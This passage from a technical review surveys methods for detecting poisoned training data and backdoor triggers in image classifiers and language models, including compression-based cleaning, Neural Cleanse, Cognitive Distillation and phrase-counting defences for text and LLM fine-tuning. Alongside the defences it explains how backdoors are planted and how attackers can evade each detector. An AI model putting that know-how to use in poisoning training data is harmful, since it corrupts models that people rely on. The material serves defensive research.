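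Li and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and mislabels only examples that were already hard to classify. On 20 Newsgroups, the defence found 67.8% of the poisoned examples, down from 87.4%, though accuracy after cleaning stayed at about 90%.

It isn't clear how much of this success comes from counting bits. A much simpler defence compares each example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, using features from the poisoned network, it removed about 45% of the clean images. But Li and colleagues also tested both methods with features from an encoder trained on the images without labels. With all five classes attacked, the neighbour method found 97.2% of the poison and removed 6.7% of the clean images, while the BIC method found 95.4% and removed 7.9%. Good features seem to matter more than the BIC. With the BIC, though, the defender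 doesn't have to choose the number of neighbours, a choice that can make a large difference. On MNIST, the neighbour method found 98% of the poison with ten neighbours and 74% with three.

### Why a backdoor might survive

None of these label-flipping attacks has a trigger. Li and colleagues also tested one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, in which faint distortions in the training images make the network misclassify particular test images. Cleaning reduced the attack's success rate from 93.0% to 45.6%, which is some evidence that the method works on more than flipped labels. But this attack doesn't depend on a shared pattern either.

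In the invented dataset of 50,000 photographs, with 500 patched images relabelled as class 0, whether the method removes the poisoned images would depend on the features. If the features mostly describe the object in the photograph, a patched lorry still resembles other lorries, and the method removes it like any other mislabelled image. If they respond strongly to the patch, the 500 images resemble one another and can form their own component within class 0. Removing that component would save about 8,000 bits, or 16 bits per poisoned image. But each image would then need to use a component that fits it less well, and with 512 features, an average loss of just over 0.03 bits per feature would cancel the saving. The method would therefore keep both the component and the poisoned images.

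This is a serious problem for the method because Li and colleagues take their CIFAR-10 and STL-10 features from the next-to-last layer of the poisoned network, which is likely to respond to a trigger it has learned. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the method would be even less likely to move the images, since they actually belong to class 0.

The method removes a car mislabelled as a ship because describing it under that label takes many bits. But a group of patched images may take few bits to describe under its false label, and the method then keeps the group in the training data.

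### A dictionary of patterns

The algorithm Krimp (Dutch for "to shrink") makes this reversal easy to see. It compresses databases in which each record is a set of items, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes (2010), in *KRIMP*, describe the data with a code table, a dictionary that gives each pattern of items its own codeword. To encode a record, Krimp goes through the patterns from longest to shortest, uses the first one that fits, and repeats this with the remaining items. A pattern's codeword takes

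−log₂(uses of this pattern / uses of all patterns)

bits. Krimp starts with a dictionary of single items and tries out frequent combinations one by one. It keeps a combination only if the dictionary and the encoded data together become shorter.

Vreeken and colleagues use a toy database of eight records. Five contain the items A, B and C, one contains A and B, one only A and one only B. A possible code table is:

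| Pattern | Uses | Codeword length |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0.68 bits |
| A, B | 1 | 3 bits |
| A | 1 | 3 bits |
| B | 1 | 3 bits |
| C | 0 | none |

If the dictionary contained only single items, each of the five identical records would take 4.8 bits. The dictionary and data together would take 39.4 bits by the formula that Vreeken and colleagues use. The table above lowers that total to 32.6 bits. Krimp's optional pruning step would then drop the pattern "A, B", because its single use saves fewer bits than its entry takes, and the total would fall to 25.8 bits.

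Smets and Vreeken, in *The Odd One Out*, turned Krimp into an anomaly detector. They build the code table from normal records and flag any new record whose code is longer than a threshold. To set the threshold, they use an inequality that holds for any distribution of code lengths with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(length ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

With k = 3, at most 10% of normal records have codes that long. Across 13 benchmark datasets, the detector ranked anomalies above normal records about as well as a standard method based on support vectors. Smets and Vreeken also tested the detector on blood measurements from 32,916 newborns without a certain rare metabolic disease and 8 with it. All 8 sick babies were among the 15 with the longest codes.

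### One poisoned record and fifty

Poisoned records do not always have long codes. Suppose a lender has 1,024 records with four unrelated fields: job, branch, loan size and outcome. Half of the loans were approved, and ordinary records are spread about evenly across 16 jobs and across 16 branches. One other job and one other branch each occur only twice in this original data. An attacker adds invented applications that combine this rare job and rare branch with the outcome "approved", so that a model trained on the records will approve anyone with that combination.

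| Record | Bits for job, branch and outcome |
|---|---|
| Ordinary record | 15 |
| Poisoned record, code table from trusted data | 25 |
| Each of 50 poisoned records, code table from the poisoned database | 6.4 |

With the trusted table, the rare job and the rare branch take 11 bits each and the outcome takes 3, so the poisoned record is an anomaly. But if Krimp builds its table from data that already contain 50 such records, the combination of all three gets its own codeword, and the poisoned records get shorter codes than the ordinary ones. A detector that looks for long codes would then rank them among the most normal records in the database.

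Smets and Vreeken allow for a few anomalies in the training data, as long as normal records are a strong majority. That is reasonable for diseases and measurement errors, which are scattered. In the example, the detector fails even though more than 95% of the records are normal, because the poisoned ones are all alike. Network security has a similar problem. Powell (2021), in *Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning*, compresses logs of running programs with frequent patterns and treats rare patterns as possible signs of an intruder. If an intruder repeated the same steps during training, the system might learn to treat them as normal.

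Looking only for groups with unusually short codes fails in the opposite way. It misses a lone mislabelled example, which has no group, and it reports every common combination of job and branch that has nothing to do with an attack. A defender with trusted data could search for records whose codes are long under the trusted table but short under the suspect one. In the example, the two lengths differ by almost 19 bits for the poisoned records and hardly at all for ordinary ones.

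Even the trusted table can miss a trigger made of common parts. Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes (2015), in *Beauty and Brains*, give the example of a population in which about half drink Coke, half drink Pepsi and almost nobody drinks both. Krimp charges for the two drinks separately, and both are common, so a person who drinks both gets a short code. Bertens and colleagues instead score a record by its least expected pair of patterns X and Y:

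log₂( P(X) P(Y) / P(X and Y) )

If one person in a thousand drinks both, the score is about 8 bits. The score could expose a trigger that combines two ordinary features, but repetition weakens the signal here too. If the attacker's records raised the share with both features to 5%, the score would be about 2.3 bits.

### Small groups and natural groups

All of these methods need the poisoned group to be large enough that describing it separately saves more bits than the description takes. The 500 patched photographs had to save 16 bits each to justify a component, and ten photographs would have to save about 800 bits each. The pixel rule for the same patch took 229 bits to state, because it describes nine pixels while a bell-curve component describes the whole image. Krimp's entries take far fewer bits than a component, but its users usually set a minimum number of records in which a combination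 must occur before Krimp tries it. Smets and Vreeken set this minimum to 15 for the newborns, so Krimp would not have considered a pattern shared by ten babies. In *Slim*, they describe an alternative to Krimp that is faster and compresses better.

The BIC is itself an approximation. Vreeken and colleagues note that it agrees with more refined forms of description length as the dataset grows but can differ strongly from them on finite samples. Li and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about small groups, because their lowest poisoning rate was about 4%.

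The choice of patterns also affects how much structure a defender can find. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, encodes one toy table in two ways. Using a dictionary of item combinations reduces the total from 92.5 to 63.3 bits, while dividing the table into dense and sparse blocks reduces it only from 118.2 to 113.4. A defender who had tried only blocks would have saved less than 5 bits. Galbrun mentions that people who design such codes can be accused of "putting your fingers on the scale".

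A poor model can also exaggerate a saving. With no attack on TREC05, the method of Li and colleagues still flagged 789 clean emails. That would be 4.5% of the training set, although their results list a false positive rate of 1.8%. They say these emails fit both classes about equally well, with average log-likelihoods of −880 for legitimate mail and −853 for spam. But a gap of 27 makes a typical flagged email at least a hundred million times as probable under the spam model, whether the unit is bits or nats. An SVM trained without these emails classified only 58.6% of them correctly, so the evidence can't be nearly that strong. The text model treats the words of an email as independent draws, so it counts related words as separate pieces of evidence.

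Natural groups also get their own components. The method found 27 or 28 components per class in clean MNIST and 11 to 15 in clean CIFAR-10. Poisoning increases the number. On MNIST, the total for five classes rose from 138 to 191 in the largest attack. But a defender who has only the poisoned data does not know the clean total.

Li and colleagues treat a separate component as suspicious only if another class explains its examples better. This still produces false alarms. Their rule counts a dataset as poisoned if even one example ends up in another class, which flags four of their five clean datasets, all except STL-10. Comparing trusted and suspect code tables would not solve the problem either, because loans from a newly opened branch could show the same difference as poisoned ones.

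## The smallest part of an image that fixes the model's answer

Mixture models and code tables describe the training data without using the network that will be trained on it. Other methods start from a trained network and measure how little of an image is enough to produce the same answer. Covering most of a lorry should change the answer if the network recognises the lorry by its shape, but will hardly matter if the network relies on a patch in the corner that is still visible. These methods count pixels, or changes in the output, instead of bits, but they look for much the same thing as the trigger rule in the invented dataset, a short condition on the pixels that determines the class.

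### One mask for all images

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search a finished model for such a condition. The defender has the model and some clean images, but needs no poisoned ones. For each class t, the method looks for a pattern of colours Δ and a mask m that together make the network assign every clean image to t. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the altered image is

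x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. With f for the network, the search minimises

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ × Σ m

over the clean images. The second term is the size of the mask in pixels, multiplied by a weight λ. The search adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class t.

This objective closely resembles a two-part code. The loss is proportional to the number of bits needed to encode the label t under the network's predictions, and λ × Σ m stands in for the bits needed to describe the trigger. But the total is not a real description length, because the success rate, rather than the number of bits needed to describe a pixel, determines λ.

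In a backdoored network, the target class should need a much smaller mask than the others. To decide what counts as much smaller, the method uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. It flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2

Suppose the masks for ten classes cover 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 71 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 7, so the smallest mask scores 5.7 and the next smallest only 1.1.

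Wang and colleagues tried this on six backdoored models. Each had a class that scored above 3, while the matching clean models all stayed below 2. The search also returned a trigger for each model, usually smaller than the one the attacker had used:

| Model | Attacker's trigger (pixels) | Recovered mask (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 |
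| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

In the last two rows, the attacker designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The recovered masks lie in a different part of the image and look nothing like the original trigger, yet they set off the same backdoor. The network evidently learned to respond to a pattern with fewer pixels than the attacker's trigger.

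The method also flagged 23 uninfected people in the model with 1,283 people. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them, or 29 people, would fall below the cut-off by chance. The full search on this model took 5.2 hours because each class needs its own mask, but stopping early for unpromising classes reduced this to 1.3 hours.

Neural Cleanse has since become a standard baseline, but it has done worse in later tests. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested it and four other defences against a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (traffic signs). The overall detection rate was 20%, which would be two of the ten combinations of defence and dataset. They then quantized the models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, as companies often do before deployment. At 8 bits, none of the defences detected anything, although the attack still succeeded more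 than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse worked on GTSRB but not on CIFAR-10.

Coarser rounding can't fully explain this, because the traffic-sign result was no worse at 4 bits than at 8. Pandey and Ye only simulated the 4-bit models, keeping the calculations in ordinary floating point. The 8-bit models used a real integer format, which may have obstructed the gradient-based search. In any case, a defender who has the full-precision model can run the search before quantizing.

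### One mask for each image

Neural Cleanse can identify a suspicious class, but it doesn't say which training images are poisoned. It also assumes that one pattern works on every image, and some later attacks give each image its own trigger. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image*, proposed a method called Cognitive Distillation that looks for a separate mask in each image. It minimises

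‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α × Σ m + β × TV(m)

where x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × δ

This time a mask value of 1 keeps the pixel and a value of 0 hides it. The first term adds up the absolute differences between the network's class scores for the full image and for the masked one. The second term makes the mask small. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so a connected shape scores lower than scattered dots. The weights α and β balance the three terms.

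The search fills hidden pixels with a random colour δ, which changes at each of its 100 steps. If it filled them with black instead, it could hide the black parts of a trigger without changing the image. When Huang and colleagues tried black, the masks kept only the white pixels of a black-and-white trigger.

The method then flags an image if its mask is small enough:

Σ m ≤ t

The defender can pick a threshold t well below the average mask size in the training set. With some trusted clean images, they can instead set t a chosen number of standard deviations below the clean average. The search doesn't use labels, and the compute it needs doesn't depend on the number of classes. But it takes 100 steps per image, or 5 million for the CIFAR-10 training set.

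Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with eleven different attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 5%, to see what the masks look like. Three of the attacks used small patches or scattered pixels, and the masks picked out the important parts of those triggers. The other eight changed the whole image, for instance by blending in a faint cartoon, adding a wave pattern, applying a photo filter or warping the picture slightly. The masks for these attacks were also small and consisted of scattered pixels away from the main object, whereas the mask for a clean image was large and followed the object's outline.

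To check that the rest of such a trigger was unnecessary, they restored the clean pixels wherever the mask was close to zero and trained new networks on the resulting images. This reduced the eight full-image triggers to about 40% of the image. At test time they used the full triggers again, and the attacks kept most of their success, with three doing slightly better than before.

So the networks did not need the whole trigger, but 40% of a CIFAR-10 image is still about 410 pixels, far more than the nine in the invented example. A wave pattern also repeats across the image, so almost any 40% of the pixels might have worked. The experiment therefore does not show that the mask found the only part that matters.

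### How well the masks find poisoned images

Huang and colleagues then compared mask size with five other methods for finding poisoned training images, across twelve attacks, three datasets and six network architectures. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for guessing.

| Method | What it treats as suspicious | Average AUROC |
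|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation | A small mask | 96.5% |
| Frequency detector | Traces of a trigger in the image's frequency spectrum | 84.6% (CIFAR-10 only) |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Low loss early in training | 83.6% |
| Activation Clustering | A separate cluster in the network's features | 82.6% |
| STRIP | A prediction that survives blending with other images | 78.6% |
| Spectral Signatures | An outlier along the main direction of the features | 63.8% |

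On CIFAR-10 alone, Cognitive Distillation averaged 95.6%, still ahead of the frequency detector. It also did well on clean-label attacks, scoring 98.8% on one that distorts images of the target class and 96.9% on the wave pattern. Mask size depends on which pixels the network uses, so the method can detect a trigger even when the image is correctly labeled, which a method based on compressing the labels would miss.

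The averages include some poor results. For the BadNets patch, the AUROC was 100% with a ResNet-18 but only 74.1% with a larger network, PreActResNet-101. AUROC also makes a detector look better than it is when poisoned images are rare. Average precision is a stricter measure. It is roughly the share of flagged images that are poisoned, averaged over thresholds. Cognitive Distillation's average precision was 76.8% overall, still well ahead of Activation Clustering's 52.0%. For the BadNets patch with PreActResNet-101, it was 12.8%, compared with about 5% for guessing.

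The method's designers also tested it against attackers who knew about it. To avoid detection, these attackers had to accept either a trigger that was easy to see or an attack that worked less often. Some style-like triggers did get larger masks, but their success rate then fell to 40% or less. These are the designers' own tests, and other people might find ways to avoid detection with smaller trade-offs.

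*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that, on models trained on images with captions, methods based on an example's distance from its neighbours consistently beat the other detectors it tested, including Cognitive Distillation.

### Small masks without an attacker

The most informative experiment for telling planted structure from natural regularities has no backdoor in it. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers for 40 yes-or-no attributes on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. For each attribute i, they took the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks and checked whether any other attribute j was unusually common among them:

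s(j, i) = (P_ij − P_j) / max(P_j, 1 − P_j)

Here P_j is the share of all training images that have attribute j, and P_ij is the share of the selected images that have it. For example, if 15% of all the faces had blond hair but 95% of the selected ones did, the score would be 0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94.

Blond hair and heavy makeup were the two highest-scoring attributes for the gender classifier. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on CelebA rely on both. The link between these attributes and gender occurs naturally in the photographs, and the network needs only a little hair or makeup to use it.

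A small mask is evidence of a shortcut, not of an attacker. Small masks are therefore useful for auditing a dataset for bias, and Huang and colleagues recommend inspecting images that have them even if there has been no attack. The toy shop's logo from the invented dataset would probably get a small mask too. A defender who removed every image with a small mask might remove many of the blond women from CelebA and leave the dataset less representative.

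### Pixels and bits

Mask size is related to the length of a trigger rule. Stating the colours of the nine-pixel patch took 216 bits, and stating those of a 400-pixel trigger would take 9,600 bits unless they followed a pattern. If the mask is small, then a fairly short condition on the pixels is enough to reproduce the network's output.

But two masks of the same size can need very different numbers of bits. The position of the 3-by-3 patch takes about 10 bits to state, while the positions of nine pixels scattered anywhere in the image would take about 71. The total variation term favours connected masks, but its weight isn't set to match this difference. The mask also ignores colour, so a plain white patch and a patch of random colours can have masks of the same size, even though the white patch takes far fewer bits to describe.

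A larger difference is that Cognitive Distillation treats each image separately. In the invented dataset, the patch saves bits because the same rule explains 500 labels. A mask for one of those images would be just as small if the other 499 had different triggers, provided the network had learned them all. This helps against attacks that vary the trigger, since one short pixel rule may not cover all the poisoned images. But the method does not use repetition, which is the most direct evidence that images share a planted pattern.

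The result also depends on the network. If the network hasn't learned the trigger, the mask will follow the object, no matter how often the trigger appears in the data. If the network has a strong simplicity bias, a clean image may get a small mask because the network uses only one easy feature. The same dataset can therefore look clean with one architecture and suspicious with another, as the results for the two ResNets suggest.

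### Testing whether the answer is stable

A cheaper approach is to alter the whole image slightly and see how much the network's output changes. Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, first train a network on the suspect data. They then make two denoised copies of every training image. One replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and the other with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. If v, v₁ and v₂ are the predicted class probabilities for the original and the two copies, the score is

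s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains on the rest. The idea is that denoising disrupts a trigger more than it disrupts an ordinary object. This has some connection with compression, because a denoiser replaces pixels with values predicted from other parts of the image, so it tends to remove details that are hard to predict. A patch of random colours is hard to predict within one image, even though it is easy to predict once the same patch has appeared in hundreds of others.

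In a test with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, removing 30% of the training set eliminated 97.4% of the poisoned images. The attack success rate dropped from almost 100% to 1.6%, and accuracy fell by less than three points. But if 4% of the images were poisoned, as in the paper's other tests of this attack, about 87% of the 15,000 removed images were clean. Removing only 20% of the data still caught 94.7% of the poisoned images, but the attack succeeded 53% of the time. Assuming the same 4%, this left about 107 poisoned images instead of 52. A filter that misses one in twenty poisoned images may therefore not help much, because so few are enough for the attack to succeed about half the time.

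The method did much worse at finding the wave pattern on traffic signs. When Zhao and Lao removed 10% of that training set, they removed 9.5% of the poisoned images, no better than choosing at random. Removing 30% of the set removed 39.9% of the poisoned images. The attack success rate still fell to 1.9%, but about three fifths of the poisoned images remained, so detection is unlikely to be the whole reason for the drop.

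A newer detector reads the same kind of measurement the other way round. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, add random noise to an image and flag it if the network's output changes too little. They argue that a trigger is built to work reliably, so noise affects it less than it affects the features of a clean image. With J noisy copies, usually three, the score is

(1/J) × Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

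which is the average of the largest change in any class probability. The threshold comes from a set of trusted clean images. With 100 of them and a target error rate of 5%, the method flags any image that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest clean one.

The two detectors can both be right if a trigger survives random noise but not smoothing. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of this, and UltraClean would miss a trigger that survived both, because its score would be low.

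Lin and colleagues focused on datasets with classes of unequal size, where many older detectors fail. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over ten attacks. IBD-PSC, a 2024 detector, was the strongest of the twelve other detectors they tested when the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest.

| Detector | Poison found, ratio 2 | Clean images flagged, ratio 2 | Poison found, ratio 100 | Clean images flagged, ratio 100 |
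|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 91% | 11% | 71% | 13% |
| IBD-PSC | 87% | 13% | 63% | 19% |
| STRIP | 51% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Activation Clustering | 37% | 18% | 15% | 2% |

STRIP and Activation Clustering, two of the methods that Cognitive Distillation outperformed in 2023, have clearly fallen behind. The comparison doesn't include Cognitive Distillation or UltraClean, so it doesn't show how well either would work with unequal classes.

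Lin and colleagues also claim a guarantee. They say that their method is certain to detect a poisoned image if the trigger δ is large enough:

‖δ‖₂ ≥ σ × ( Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

The left side is the trigger's size, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. On the right, σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The probability of the target class is p with the trigger and at most q for a noisy image without it. ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the trigger's size must be at least about 1.26. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3-by-3 colour patch that changes every value by 0.5 has a size of about 2.6, which is large enough.

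The guarantee's weak point is ζ, which the defender cannot observe directly. Lin and colleagues use the detection threshold in its place. But a poisoned image that scores below the threshold already counts as detected, so this substitution assumes much of what the guarantee should prove.

A second guarantee limits the share of clean images wrongly flagged to about 6%, given 100 trusted images and a target of 5%. In the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10 with these settings, the share ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%. One possible reason for the higher rates is that the network has already trained on the images under inspection but not on the trusted ones. It may therefore give steadier answers on the inspected images, which would make clean ones look poisoned.

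The size condition also gives an attacker a reason to use a weaker trigger. When Lin and colleagues tested triggers smaller than those in their certification experiments, the method still found 99.7% of the poisoned images in a balanced dataset, but 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. The attacker had to poison 10% of the data to make such weak triggers work, whereas a stronger trigger needed only 0.3% in one of their earlier tests on digits.

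## Repeated words and phrases in text data

Searching for a trigger is easier in text than in images because text consists of separate words. A phrase inserted by an attacker is identical in every poisoned example, so a defender can look for it by counting phrases before anyone trains a network.

### Counting what repeats

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, treat a backdoor as a form of memorisation. A language model can memorise a whole document that appears many times in its training data. They argue that it can likewise memorise one element of a sentence, together with a label, if that element recurs in otherwise different examples. The element can be a word, a phrase, a grammatical structure or a style, such as that of the Bible. Its duplication frequency is

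Q(e) = (number of examples containing e) / (number of examples)

Their abstract claims that duplicated elements are necessary for a successful backdoor. The theorem behind this says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R < R̂ + √( (ln d + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

R is the model's expected error on new examples that contain the trigger, R̂ is its error on the N training examples that contain it, and d is the number of different models that training could produce. The right-hand side shrinks as N grows, so enough repetition guarantees that the backdoor works on new inputs. Repetition isn't necessary, though, because the error can be low even when its upper limit is high.

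The limit is also useless for real networks. For a network with 100 million parameters of 32 bits each, ln d is about 2.2 billion, so even with 692 poisoned examples the limit on the error is about 1,300, although the error can't exceed 1. The limit is much tighter if d counts short rules instead. With 15,104 words and two labels, the rule "this word means this label" takes about 15 bits to state. With the same 692 examples, the expected error is then within 0.10 of the training error, with 95% confidence. So the theorem supports a link between short rules and easy learning only if the network behaves as though it were choosing among short rules.

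Their experiment is better evidence. They poisoned a version of SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, that had 6,920 training examples. The attack succeeded less than half the time with 25 or fewer poisoned examples, and the success rate rose as they added more.

The Bad Memorization Cleanser defence trains a model on the suspect data and lists every element with a duplication frequency above 0.5%. In SST-2, 368 of the 15,104 words pass this threshold. Most are ordinary words such as "the", so the method tests each candidate by inserting it into training examples that lack it. If the model's predictions for more than 85% of these examples switch to the same label, the method treats the candidate as a trigger, removes every example that contains it and retrains the model. It handles repeated sentences, structures and styles in much the same way.

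The table shows how often four attacks succeeded, averaged over SST-2, a hate-speech dataset (HSOL) and a collection of news articles (AG News). The last column shows the result of removing exactly the poisoned examples.

| Trigger | No defence | With the defence | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Grammatical structure | 95.0% | 16.5% | 14.3% |
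| Biblical style | 78.7% | 10.8% | 12.8% |

Most of the remaining attack successes are therefore ordinary mistakes. Average accuracy on clean text fell from 92.7% to 91.9%. The defence also reduced the success of a clean-label attack on SST-2 from 96.4% to 10.8%, because it checks what the trigger does to the model, not whether the training labels are wrong.

Over ten runs in each setting, the method found every planted trigger. It raised false alarms only on the hate-speech data with a rare-word trigger, where it also flagged three common insults. Inserting any of them makes the model label a text offensive, so they are natural triggers. Wang and colleagues say that removing the examples with these words makes no significant difference, but in that setting accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.2%. Removing only the poisoned examples would have left it at 94.1%.

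The 0.5% threshold is a more serious limitation. It corresponds to 35 examples in this version of SST-2, and the smallest attack tested had about 59. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, 59 might also be enough to plant a backdoor in a dataset of a million, where they would make up 0.006%. The defender could lower the threshold, but each extra candidate word needs its own test, and halving the threshold on SST-2 raises the number of candidates from 368 to 717. The trigger can also be an ordinary concept, such as a public figure's name, that clean text often mentions.

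### Words that go with a label

Repeating a single rare word saves very little in the text itself. Most of the saving is in the labels, if the word predicts them. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, measure this link without training a model. For each word and label, they compute

z = (p̂ − p) / √( p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of examples containing the word, p̂ is the share of those examples with the label, and p is the label's share of the whole dataset. The score is the gap between the two shares, in units of the variation expected by chance.

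Suppose a dataset has 10,000 film reviews, half of them negative. An attacker puts the meaningless word "mb" into 100 reviews and labels them all negative. The score is then 0.5 / √(0.25/100) = 10. The table compares "mb" with two ordinary words, using invented counts. The last column shows how many bits each word saves in encoding the labels, compared with a code based only on the fact that half the reviews are negative.

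| Word | Reviews containing it | Share negative | z | Label bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mb | 100 | 100% | 10.0 | 100 |
| terrible | 200 | 90% | 11.3 | 106 |
| the | 6,000 | 51% | 1.5 | 2 |

The z-score is closely related to description length. When p̂ is close to p, the rule saves about 0.72 × z² bits, and stating it takes about 15 bits in either case. But "terrible" scores higher than the planted word. He et al. assume that a legitimate simple feature should be spread evenly over the labels, which is plainly untrue of words that express an opinion, such as "terrible".

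The triggers stand out mainly because they appear in so many examples. If all n examples containing a word have the same label, and that label makes up half the dataset, the word's z-score is √n. The experiments poisoned 20% of a larger version of SST-2, with 67,349 examples, which gives a z-score of about 116. The defense then removed examples containing words whose scores were at least 18 standard deviations from the average. Even with random labels, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 1, so a trigger in 100 examples would escape, and one would need to appear in at least 324 to be caught.

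Unlike the label code for the invented image dataset, the z-score can expose a clean-label attack. It compares the labels that appear with a word only to how common each label is overall, so a trigger that always appears with one label gets a high score even if all the labels are correct. The disadvantage is that ordinary words that predict the label also get high scores.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the word scores caught every example with an inserted rare word or sentence in all four datasets that He and colleagues tested. The method removed at most 3.6% of the clean examples when the trigger was a rare word, but up to 24.6% when it was a sentence, probably because the inserted sentences contain ordinary words that become associated with the target label.

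The scores even caught most examples of a grammatical trigger. The attacker rewrites each text to begin with a subordinate clause, which probably makes words such as "when" more common under the target label. The method missed at most 1.2% of these examples on three datasets, but 25.9% on AG News. Scoring grammatical structures as well reduced this to 7.2%, but the method then removed 32.1% of the clean articles, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, with about 1,550 poisoned articles left in the training data.

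The word scores also worked at some lower poisoning rates. On QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, they missed 0.4% of the examples with the grammatical trigger when 1% of the data was poisoned. An older method that clusters the network's features missed 99.3%. But on SST-2 at the same rate, the word scores missed 17.1%, and the attack still succeeded 38.2% of the time, down from 75.6%. For comparison, a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's label to 16.9% of the rewritten texts.

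### Comparing responses with a reference model

*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for repetition in the responses, because a model that writes free text has no fixed set of labels to correlate with words. In the paper's attacks, a trigger in the prompt makes the model add a fixed sentence, such as "Get out of my way!", to an otherwise normal translation or answer.

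One way to find poisoned examples is to give every training prompt to a reference model, a smaller model that does the same task. Each training response is then split into sentences, and each sentence is scored by the share of its word pairs that also occur in the reference model's response. An example is suspicious if any sentence scores below 10%. A planted sentence such as "Get out of my way!" would normally score zero, but a good translation that uses different words may also score zero.

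The method then represents each suspicious response by its TF-IDF scores, which count how often each word occurs and give more weight to words that few responses contain. The weight is roughly −log of the share of responses that contain the word, which is also the number of bits needed to encode a word that appears in that share of cases. A clustering algorithm groups responses with similar scores. The method keeps the most scattered group, on the assumption that clean responses vary, and removes the other groups as poisoned.

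Chen and colleagues used CoQA, a set of questions and answers, and two collections of Chinese–English translations. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the examples. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that the method found.

| Dataset | Rare word | Two interjections together | Grammatical structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| WMT18 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
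| CoQA | 96.1% | 95.9% | 98.2% |

In all nine cases, the method removed 0.0% of the clean examples. The attack never succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the filtered data. Without filtering, it succeeded between 80% and 99% of the time.

These results depend on some poison being present. On unpoisoned versions of the same datasets, the method removed 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of the examples. It always treats one group as clean and the rest as poisoned, so it reports an attack whenever it finds more than one group.

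Neither step works well alone when poison is rare. In a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% poison and a rare-word trigger, the reference model alone flagged 14.9% of the clean examples, and clustering alone flagged 23.2%. Using both steps flagged no clean examples but found only 65.4% of the poisoned ones.

The combination is still sensible. It looks for responses that resemble one another but have a low probability under a trusted model, which is similar to the comparison of trusted and suspect code tables suggested for Krimp. The trusted model doesn't have to be large. A reference model with 2 million parameters flagged 29.7% of the clean translations as suspicious, but one with 78 million flagged 14.9%, and one with 610 million flagged only slightly fewer, 13.8%. Chen and colleagues also planted a different backdoor in the reference models and got almost identical results. Open-ended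 questions would be harder, because two good answers may share almost no word pairs.

An attacker can exploit the assumption that poisoned responses resemble one another. A reference model would flag the random gibberish in Souly and colleagues' attack as suspicious, but the clustering step might keep it in the training data because random responses barely resemble one another.

### An entropy score

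Surendrababu and Nagaraj (2025), in *A Chaos Driven Metric for Backdoor Attack Detection*, look for a similar loss of variety without a reference model. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers from a pretrained language model, and feed each number to a simulated neuron whose output follows a chaotic path. They compute features from these paths, including one called energy. They then cluster the transformed examples and compare the entropy of the energy feature in the poisoned and clean groups.

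| Dataset, 5% poisoned | Poisoned examples | Clean, target class | Clean, other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Toxic comments | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Fake news | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

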